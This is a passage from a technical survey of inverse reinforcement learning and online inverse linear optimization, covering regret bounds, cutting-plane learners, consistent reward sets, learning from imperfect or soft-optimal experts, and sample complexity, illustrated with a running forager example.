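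In the single hard problem, the expert chooses a number a between −1 and 1. The situation is a random direction s, and the score is −2|a| + a + a(s·u), where u is a list of d unknown weights. The true u is zero, so the expert always chooses a = 0, and each demonstration shows only that s·u lies between −3 and 1. The weights u that fit all the demonstrations form a polytope around zero, and exactly d demonstrations determine each of its corners. Every inequality in the argument above then becomes an equality, and the average mismatch rate is exactly d/(T + 1).

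### From mismatches to total regret

In each round of online learning, the learner sees a set of options, recommends one, and then sees which one the expert takes. When the two differ, the learner's recommendation may be much worse than the expert's choice or almost as good, so researchers measure total regret, the sum of the value lost in every round. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) argues that regret is an appropriate measure because choices can't reveal parts of the weights that never affect them.

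An adversary that has seen everything the learner has done may now choose the options. In the standard version, the expert's weight vector and every option's feature vector have length at most one.

Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, trace how the bounds on total regret over T rounds improved. The first, from 2017, grew like √T. Besbes and colleagues, whose uncertainty angle and circumcenter were described earlier in the discussion of width, lowered it to d⁴ log T, and a method that uses the centroid of the possible weights reached d log T. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, point out that both logarithmic methods have to maintain a region described by O(T) inequalities, so each round takes longer than the last. Their method also reaches d log T, but its work per round doesn't grow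 with T.

A bound of d log T means that the average regret goes to zero, but the total could still grow forever. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) gave the first bound proportional to d and independent of T. The method uses a finite list of candidate weight vectors, spaced closely enough that one is near the true weights. Each vector counts as one vote for every option that is nearly optimal under it, and the learner recommends the option with the most votes.

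After the expert chooses, the learner deletes the candidates that disapproved of the expert's choice and doubles the votes of those that approved of it but not of the learner's recommendation. The total number of votes can't increase, because the recommendation had at least as many votes as the expert's choice. The candidate near the truth is never deleted, and its votes double whenever the learner makes a large enough mistake. If N candidates start with one vote each, the learner can make at most log₂ N such mistakes.

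With a single spacing ε, N grows like (1/ε)^d, so there are about d log(1/ε) large mistakes. Each of the other rounds may add a loss of up to 2ε, or up to 2εT over T rounds. To keep that total small, the learner must set ε near 1/T, and the large mistakes then add a loss of about d log T. Dewasurendra avoids this trade-off by using all the spacings 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on in one vote. The number of mistakes with a loss above 2^(−j) is then at most about d·j, which is the same growth as in Amin and colleagues' lower bound. Smaller mistakes are more numerous, but each adds less loss. Since the sum of j/2^j over all j is 2, the total loss is at most proportional to d.

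The drawback is that the number of candidates grows like T raised to a multiple of d. The winning option also may not be the best under any single weight vector, so the learner predicts choices without identifying what the expert values.

A month later, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also achieved regret of order d, with a learner that commits to one weight vector before it sees the options and needs only about d² arithmetic steps per round. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reduced the order to √d with a randomised method, but with a very large constant and no polynomial limit on the running time. In October, Gupta and colleagues gave a deterministic, polynomial-time learner whose total regret is below 13√d for every T. An automated AI system found the proof,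 which Gupta and colleagues checked themselves and in the proof language Lean.

| Learner | Bound on total regret | Value for d = 8 | Commits to one weight vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | order d log T | grows with T | yes |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | about 9.2d + 6 | 79 | no |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | about 20.8d | 166 | yes |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | 2²¹√d, on average | 5.9 million | no |
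| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | about 12.8√d | 36 | yes |

No learner can guarantee a total loss smaller than some constant times √d. Suppose each of the expert's weights is 1/√d or −1/√d, with random signs. In round i, the adversary offers a choice between one unit of feature i and minus one unit. The learner can't infer the sign of weight i from earlier rounds, so it chooses wrongly half the time on average, and each error loses 2/√d in reward. The expected total loss over d rounds is therefore √d. Cai and colleagues show that a lower bound of this order holds even if the learner finds out after each round exactly how much it lost.

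A learner with finite total regret can still make infinitely many mistakes if the regret from each one shrinks fast enough. It must eventually stop making mistakes if all feature vectors consist of whole numbers of limited size, because only finitely many differences between options are possible and the regret from a mistake can't become arbitrarily small. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves finite regret and finitely many mistakes for choices of this kind.

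### Cutting planes without a cone

The learners in Cai et al. and Gupta et al. both solve a simpler game, in which a point is hidden in a ball. In each round, the learner picks a point p, and an adversary answers with a plane through p and says which side the hidden point is on. The learner's loss is the distance from the hidden point to the plane.

To turn a recommendation problem into this game, let the hidden point be the expert's weights w, and let p be the learner's current estimate. The learner recommends the best option under p. Let δ be the features of the expert's choice minus those of the recommendation. The expert's choice is best under w and the recommendation is best under p, so

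w·δ ≥ 0 ≥ p·δ, and therefore (w − p)·δ ≥ w·δ ≥ 0.

So w is on the positive side of the plane through p perpendicular to δ. The learner's regret, w·δ, is at most (w − p)·δ, which equals the length of δ times the distance from w to the plane. Since δ has length at most 2, the total regret is at most twice the total payment in the game.

Suppose the forager's weights are (1, 2), the estimate is (1, 1), and she can have eight berries or seven nuts. The learner recommends the berries, but she takes the nuts, so δ is (−8, 7). Her choice implies −8w₁ + 7w₂ ≥ 0. The plane through the estimate gives only the weaker constraint −8w₁ + 7w₂ ≥ −1. In the game, the observer therefore loses some of the information her choice gives about the cone.

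Cai and colleagues' learner stores only the point p and a matrix H, which records how much p has already moved in each direction, rather than these inequalities. After a mistake, it moves p towards the expert's choice, taking shorter steps in directions it has explored before. Cai and colleagues prove that the total loss is finite if the squares of certain step sizes s₁, s₂, … have a finite sum. In one dimension, H is a single number h, and s² = 1/h. Earlier methods add a constant to h in each round t, so h grows like t and the sum of s² over T rounds grows like log T. Cai and colleagues instead add an amount proportional to √h, so h grows like t² and the sum of s² stays finite.

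Increasing H also increases the distance from p to the hidden point, as the proof measures it. Cai and colleagues must therefore keep each increase small, which makes their result weaker by a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues use larger increases, but cancel each one after p has moved far enough in its direction from where p was when the increase was made. Cancelling an increase reduces the measured distance, which largely offsets what the increase added.

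Neither learner keeps the cone, so the estimate may contradict choices the learner has already seen. Suppose a nut is worth 2.8 berries to the forager, and Gupta and colleagues' learner starts at (0, 0).

| The learner recommends | The forager takes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | one berry | (0.24, 0) |
| four berries | three nuts | (0.07, 0.14) |
| five berries | two nuts | (−0.11, 0.21) |

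The last estimate gives berries a negative value, so if the first choice were repeated, the learner would again recommend choosing nothing over a berry. Even so, its total regret stays below the bound.

### Is it costly to stay inside the cone?

Fatemi and colleagues also use their single hard problem to prove a lower bound on total regret. Each mistake on that problem adds at least 1 to the regret, however many demonstrations the learner has seen, so the learner's average regret in round t is at least d/t. Over T rounds this adds up to at least d log((T + 1)/(d + 1)), which grows without limit. Their learner always uses weights that fit every past choice, whereas Gupta and colleagues' learner may use weights that don't fit some of them, and its regret is bounded. The extra log T might therefore come from staying inside the cone.

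The two results use different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. Fatemi and colleagues' problem has d + 1 weights, including the fixed one, and its true weight vector has length one, as Gupta and colleagues require. But two of its options can be √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, while points in the unit ball can be at most 2 apart. After adjusting for this, Gupta and colleagues' bound for the same problem is about 20.2√(d + 1). For d = 8 that is about 60, and the lower bound for corner-picking learners exceeds it after about 17,000 rounds. The units therefore don't explain the difference in growth, which appears even though the situations are random.

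But the single-problem lower bound from Fatemi and colleagues applies only to learners that pick corners, so it doesn't cover the incenter. In the same problem, a learner that chooses the shortest fitting weight vector immediately picks u = 0, the true value, and never makes a mistake. For the incenter, Fatemi and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order d log(T/d) in random situations. According to Gupta and colleagues' survey, a cutting-plane method that keeps a region of possible weights still has regret independent of T, although its bound is exponential in d.

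Even an observer who picks a corner can have bounded total regret. When the forager's two options differ by a unit vector in a random direction, an observer who plans with one edge of the wedge is wrong with probability 1/(T + 1), as before. But the observer is now wrong only when the two options are nearly tied, so the regret from a mistake also shrinks roughly like 1/T. The average regret per round falls like 1/T², and the expected total stays below 2.3 however long the observer continues. The logarithm in Fatemi and colleagues' problem arises because mistakes there become less frequent but not smaller.

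Comparisons between published rates must also account for the size of the weights. If each weight can lie between −1 and 1, the weight vector can be as long as √d, so the lower bound of √d times this length becomes d. The lower bound of order d reported by Sakaue and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues. The problem is easier if the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. For this case, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) proves a bound on total regret of order log(d + 1) when the expert is optimal.

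Learning can also be easier than you'd expect from the number of features. If all the options in all rounds vary in only k directions, a version of Cai and colleagues' learner has total regret of at most 84k, and it doesn't need to know k in advance. The expert's weights in the remaining directions stay completely unknown, but they never affect a choice.

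## What becomes of the cone when the expert errs or the data are limited?

Suppose the forager is distracted one day in ten and takes route D, which yields nothing. Her average harvest falls to (2.7, 1.8), which lies inside the quadrilateral of possible harvests, so only zero weights fit. An observer who treats both routes as optimal must conclude that B and D tie, which means 3w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, and that line meets her wedge only at zero. Slips towards A would mislead the observer differently, by leaving only the ray (2, 1), as a coin toss between A and B does.

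Limited data can have the same effect even when the expert never errs. Suppose the yields vary with the weather, and the observer knows each route's true average but estimates the expert's average from a few weeks of harvests. An estimate of (2.9, 2) lies inside the quadrilateral and again leaves zero as the only weight vector that fits. An estimate of (3.1, 2.1) lies outside the quadrilateral and widens the wedge from 45 to 50.6 degrees.

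### Allowing a shortfall

The usual remedy is to ask only that the expert come within some amount ε of the best possible value:

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for every reachable μ.

Huang and colleagues call the set of weights that pass this test the consistent reward polytope. Their separation oracle accommodates the slack simply by comparing the expert's shortfall with ε instead of zero.

The set is no longer a cone. Each inequality becomes w·v ≥ −ε, so its boundary plane does not pass through the origin, and any short enough weight vector fits. With ε = 0.2, (−0.04, −0.04) fits the choice of B, because going home with nothing would be better by only 0.2. The observer therefore has to fix the scale of the weights for ε to be meaningful. In the table, the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the berry weight b determines both weights.

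| What the forager does | ε | Berry weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Takes B every day | 0 | 0.25 to 0.667 |
| Takes B every day | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.733 |
| Takes D one day in ten | 0.2 | none |
| Takes D one day in ten | 0.25 | 0.244 to 0.5 |
| Takes D one day in ten | 0.3 | 0.231 to 0.677 |

The smallest ε that leaves any weights selects those under which the expert's mistakes lose the least reward, and these need not be close to her true weights. For the distracted forager, this ε is 0.225, and the only weights that remain are (0.25, 0.75), where B and C tie. If her true weights are (0.5, 0.5), her slips actually reduce her reward by 0.25 a day.

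Huang and colleagues also mention a relative version, in which the expert earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best value. This inequality still holds when w is multiplied by any positive number, so the set is a cone again. The distracted forager's harvest of (2.7, 1.8) is exactly 90 percent of B's, so with ε = 0.1 the observer recovers the original 45-degree wedge. But a relative shortfall makes sense only if the best value is positive and the zero point of reward is not arbitrary, because adding the same reward to every route would change which weights satisfy the inequality.

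### Acting for the worst case

Huang and colleagues look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set, not for the true weights. In their example, an expert takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. Apprenticeship methods that require a policy to do at least as well as the expert under every reward return the top route. The worst-case rule selects the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

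In the environment where the expert gave the demonstration, the rule can improve on the expert's guarantee by at most ε, because no policy beats the expert by more than ε under any weight vector in the set. For the forager with ε = 0.2, always taking B guarantees 2.2. Replacing B with C one day in four gives an average harvest of (2.25, 2.25), which is worth 2.25 under any weights that sum to one.

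The rule matters more in a new environment. If the new valley has mushrooms and the forager's old valley had none, her choices there don't limit the weight on mushrooms, so a cautious planner avoids them. Huang and colleagues' agents likewise avoid states that might do harm.

The normalisation matters here too, because Huang and colleagues' general definition lets each weight range from −1 to 1. This range includes the zero reward, so no policy can guarantee more than zero. With any slack, the set also contains small negative weights, under which every non-empty harvest has negative value. Route D would then be the only choice that maximises the forager's worst-case reward. Huang and colleagues' two-route example avoids this because it considers only mixtures of two rewards.

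### Learning from several imperfect experts

A second, weaker expert can narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations if the observer knows how weak that expert is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies one optimal expert together with others whose losses have known limits. For example, a racing team can watch professionals, test drivers and trainees.

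Suppose the forager takes B, and her cousin, who has the same tastes, always takes A. If the observer knows that the cousin loses at most 0.5 a day by taking A instead of B, then 2 − 3b ≤ 0.5, so b is at least 0.5. This shrinks the range of berry weights from 0.25–0.667 to 0.5–0.667. The range would stay the same if the cousin also took B. It would also stay the same if the limit on the loss were 1.25 or more, because A is worse than B by at most 1.25 for all weights in the original range.

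The same holds over many steps. A weaker expert's loss equals the discounted sum of the value-function certificate's penalties along its path, so an upper bound ξ on this loss is a linear constraint on those penalties. Poiani and colleagues show that if the weaker expert always takes the penalised action in some state, the penalty there is at most ξ. Without the bound on loss, the penalty could be as large as 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9.

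Estimating this smaller set requires at least as much data as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone, and it can require much more if the weaker experts rarely take some of their actions. Poiani and colleagues study the case with a separate reward for every state-action pair and leave linear features for later work.

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that the expert is optimal. Each demonstrator k has a limit ε_k on how far its value may fall below the optimum, and a reward qualifies if every demonstrator stays within its limit under that reward. A single value function can still certify this, as long as the upper bound it gives on the optimal value exceeds each demonstrator's value by no more than ε_k.

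Two suboptimal gatherers can determine the weights exactly, whereas an optimal one leaves a wedge of possible weights. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), so that A is worth 2, B 2.5 and C 1.5. One gatherer always takes A and loses 0.5, while another always takes C and loses 1. If the observer knows that their losses are at most these amounts, the first gatherer's choices imply b ≥ 0.5 and the second's imply b ≤ 0.5, so b must be 0.5.

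Much of the information comes from the limits, though, rather than the behaviour. With looser limits of 0.6 and 1.1, the range is 0.467 to 0.525. Limits of 0.4 and 0.9 are too strict and no weights fit, so the observer at least learns that something is wrong. But if the observer sees only A's gatherer and sets the limit at 0.4, the remaining range starts at 0.533 and excludes the true weight without any sign of a problem.

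Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when the newcomer's limit is below its largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. For the cousin who takes A, that threshold was 1.25. They also give a condition that is easier to check, with occupancies and rewards each summing to one. If earlier demonstrators used Z state-action pairs and the newcomer spends a share α of its time on other pairs, a limit below α/Z is enough. The proof uses a reward spread evenly over the Z old pairs. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the newcomer falls short by α/Z. The condition is demanding. If Z is 50 and α is 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.004 to meet it.

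### How much do imperfect experts reveal?

Kim and colleagues give two bounds on the gap, which is the largest shortfall that any surviving reward assigns to the truly best policy. Both assume that the limits don't exclude the target rewards.

One bound on the gap depends on how close the demonstrators come to the best policy. For any weighted average of their occupancy measures, the gap is at most the average of their limits, with the same weights, plus the sum of absolute differences between the averaged occupancy and the optimal one. The distracted forager's occupancy is 0.9 on B and 0.1 on D, so its absolute differences from always taking B sum to 0.2. If every route has its own reward and her limit is 0.1, the bound is 0.3 and the actual gap is 0.11.

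The other bound can apply even when no demonstrator is near the optimum, as with the gatherers who took A and C. Call a reward bad if the best policy would lose more than δ under it, and good if it makes the best policy optimal. A demonstrator rules out a bad reward if two conditions hold. First, the demonstrator's loss under some good reward is within δ of its limit. Second, the best policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under the bad reward than under that good one. Together, these conditions push the demonstrator's loss under the bad reward above its limit. If the demonstrators rule out every bad reward this way, the gap is at most δ.

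For example, at the good weights (0.5, 0.5), a gatherer who takes C loses 1, which is exactly the limit. At a berry weight of 0.8, A is the best route and beats B by 0.4, while B's lead over C grows from 1 to 2.2. The gatherer's loss therefore grows to 0.4 + 2.2 = 2.6.

Kim and colleagues contrast the intersection method with methods that fit one reward to all the data. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes that people choose better actions more often, and it picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. Suppose one demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and a crowd always takes the wrong one. If the crowd's limit is so loose that it excludes no rewards, their data don't affect the result of the intersection method. The maximum-entropy method gives their actions the same weight as anyone else's, so a large enough crowd makes the wrong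 action look better.

Their counterexample for ranking methods is less convincing. It has one demonstrator who always takes the best action, two who mostly take a middling one, and one who takes the worst. The ranking method is given only the comparisons that place each of the first three above the last, and it assigns all the reward to the middling action. If it is also given the two comparisons that place the best demonstrator above the middling ones, it assigns all the reward to the best action.

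The experiments test both kinds of evidence in a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that allow jumps to other cells. In one series, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so each new demonstrator was better than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 runs of 40 steps and had a limit of 0.1. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

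| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more portals than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The lower half is more interesting because none of its 20 demonstrators was better than the others, while the last demonstrator in the upper half was optimal. The result is partly due to the baseline rule for choosing a reward from the set. If the rewards sum to one over the grid's 2,000 state-action pairs, a limit of 0.1 can only exclude rewards that put more than 0.1 on a single pair, so a reward spread thinly over the grid passes regardless of what the demonstrators do.

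Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the five tools and made dummy calls for the rest. They measured how often the model scored a correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. With the intersection method, this rate rose from 63.7 percent with one demonstrator to 75.2 percent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 percent, worse than guessing, because it rewarded the dummy calls that filled the data. They compared scores but didn't train a model to act on them.

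In practice, the observer doesn't know the limits in advance. Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune, starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

### When mistakes follow a rule

The limits say how much an expert loses but nothing about which mistakes it makes. A stronger assumption is that the expert is *soft-optimal*, which means that it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are. Such an agent takes action a in state s with probability

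π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q and V now include the bonus for variety. As λ goes to zero, the agent becomes an ordinary optimal one.

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting the same equation for another action b gives Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)). For a given λ, the ratio of the two probabilities therefore determines exactly how much better one action is than the other, whereas an optimal expert's choice of a gives only the inequality Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,b).

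With weights (1, 1) and λ = 1, the forager takes B on 66.2 percent of days, A on 24.4, C on 9.0 and D on 0.4. The logarithm of the ratio of B's frequency to A's is 1, so −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. For B and C it is 2, so 3w₁ − w₂ = 2. The only solution is (1, 1), so the wedge shrinks to a point. If the observer doesn't know λ, the frequencies determine the weights only up to a positive scale factor, and the wedge shrinks to a ray instead.

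With many states, some freedom remains. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v on the states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

reward(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a)v(s′).

This is the same method as in the value-function certificate, except that the observer now knows the penalties. Ten states with four actions each have 40 unknown rewards, and the choice probabilities give 30 equations, which leaves the same ten dimensions of shaping rewards as before.

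Linear features can remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. If two weight vectors produce the same soft-optimal policy, their difference gives a pure shaping reward, so it belongs to the cone's lineality space. If the agent can reach every state and that space contains only zero, one soft-optimal expert's policy determines the weights.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether the reward can be identified from two soft-optimal experts who share it but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each expert's policy and value function determine a reward, and setting the two rewards equal gives linear equations in the two unknown value functions. Without features, these equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank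 2|S| − 1. With d independent features, the weights are also unknown, and if the features can't express a constant reward, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to determine the weights exactly.

Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and productivity, with 20 levels each, and the firm's decisions don't affect its productivity. Without features, no number of experts can identify the reward, because a bonus for productive years would never change a decision. Two firms facing different amounts of random variation in productivity gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment. The rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights (1, 1, −1).

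Even the unidentified reward could still predict what a firm would do under much larger variation. Rolland and colleagues prove that such predictions work whenever the equations from observing an expert in the new environment would already follow from the old ones.

All this requires precise probabilities. The forager with weights (1, 1) takes D about once in 224 days, so an observer who watches for a season will probably never see it and would estimate its probability as zero, which has no defined logarithm. Her other choices provide enough information here, but with more features a rare action may be the only one that provides some equation. Errors in the transition probabilities are also a problem, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to be large enough relative to the error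 in the transition matrices. With four actions and γ = 0.9, it has to be more than about 2.5 times that error.

The formula may also predict the wrong mistakes. The distracted forager takes B on nine days and D on the tenth, and never A or C. With λ = 1, the weights that make her choices most likely are about (0.87, 1.12), well inside her wedge, so the soft model does much better than the exact cone, which had shrunk to zero. But it predicts that she takes A on 17 percent of days and D on half a percent, instead of the 10 percent observed.

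### Estimating the whole set from samples

So far the observer has known how the environment works. If the observer must learn this from samples too, the estimated set of rewards will differ from the true one. We can measure the difference with the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For the berry weights, the Hausdorff distance between the ranges 0.25–0.667 and 0.2–0.733 is 0.067, because 0.733 is that far from 0.667, the nearest point of the smaller range.

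Metelli and colleagues use this distance for tasks with H steps and a separate reward between −1 and 1 for every state, action and step. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. The learner may ask for a sample of the next state, and of the expert's action, anywhere. To get within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, any method needs on the order of

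H³|S||A| (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples in the worst case, or H² instead of H³ if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The extra |S| arises because the estimate has to be good for every reward in the set at once, so the learner needs the full distribution of next states and not just one average over it.

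However, the constants in the lower bound and the guarantee for uniform sampling differ greatly. For ten states, four actions, twelve steps, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a known expert policy, the lower bound is about 29,000 samples, while the guarantee requires about seven billion.

These results depend on the rewards being unrestricted. If the estimated transition probabilities are slightly off, small changes to the rewards of individual actions can compensate, so the set of rewards that fit moves only slightly. Restricting the rewards can rule out such changes. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert picks an action that leads to state s₊ slightly more than half the time and otherwise to s₋. The alternative leads to each equally often, so the expert must value s₊ at least as much as s₋. If the learner estimates that the expert's action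 leads to s₊ slightly less than half the time, it concludes the opposite. The true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error. Requiring the same reward at every step, or a minimum gap between the expert's action and the others, causes similar jumps.

A short list of features is a restriction of the same kind. Suppose one path yields a nut on 51 percent of days and another on 50 percent, and the forager, who likes nuts, takes the first. An observer who estimates the first path's rate at 49 percent infers that she dislikes nuts.

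### Why features don't reduce the number of expert samples

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* shows that, in the linear setting described earlier, learning the whole set of weights takes a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, although the reward has only d weights rather than a separate value for every state. This holds for any method that reliably gets close to the true set in Hausdorff distance, even in the easiest case, where the learner can ask a deterministic expert for its action in any state.

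The reason is the collapse described in the discussion of features, where one unexpected action among a million states reduced the cone to zero. To rule that out, the learner has to check essentially every state. If the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states it visits, it can explore the environment in a number of runs that grows like H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states.

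So the trouble lies in the yes-or-no test for membership, which rejects even a reward that fits the expert almost perfectly. The paper proposes to score rewards instead. The *non-compatibility* of a reward is the expert's shortfall under it:

best possible value under r − the expert's value under r.

Rewards in the cone score zero, and higher scores mean a worse fit.

The paper's example is a person who always chooses a muffin, worth 1 to her, over a cake worth 0.99 and a vegetable soup worth −1. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 scores only 0.01, while a reward that gives the soup 1 and the others −1 scores 2. Both are outside the feasible set, but the first reward's low score shows that it is nearly right.

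A reward can score well and still be far from the true one. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although she hates soup. The demonstrations only show her eating muffins, so nothing in her behaviour counts against this reward. Scaling down a reward also scales down its score. Dividing the soup-lover's reward by 200 lowers its score from 2 to 0.01, and the zero reward gets a perfect score of 0, so scores are comparable only between rewards on the same scale.

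The observer sets a threshold and accepts every reward whose score is below it, which amounts to allowing a shortfall ε. The paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the expert's data. Given a reward, it then estimates the best value by planning and the expert's value from the demonstrations. With linear rewards, the second estimate needs only the expert's feature expectations. A rare odd action hardly changes these averages, so the number of demonstrations needed no longer depends on the number of states. It grows like H³d log(1/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

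If the scores are accurate to within ε and the threshold is also ε, the algorithm accepts every reward in the true set, and any other reward it accepts has a true score of at most 2ε. The algorithm tests one reward at a time, so it does not have to describe the whole set, but the observer must still choose which rewards to test.
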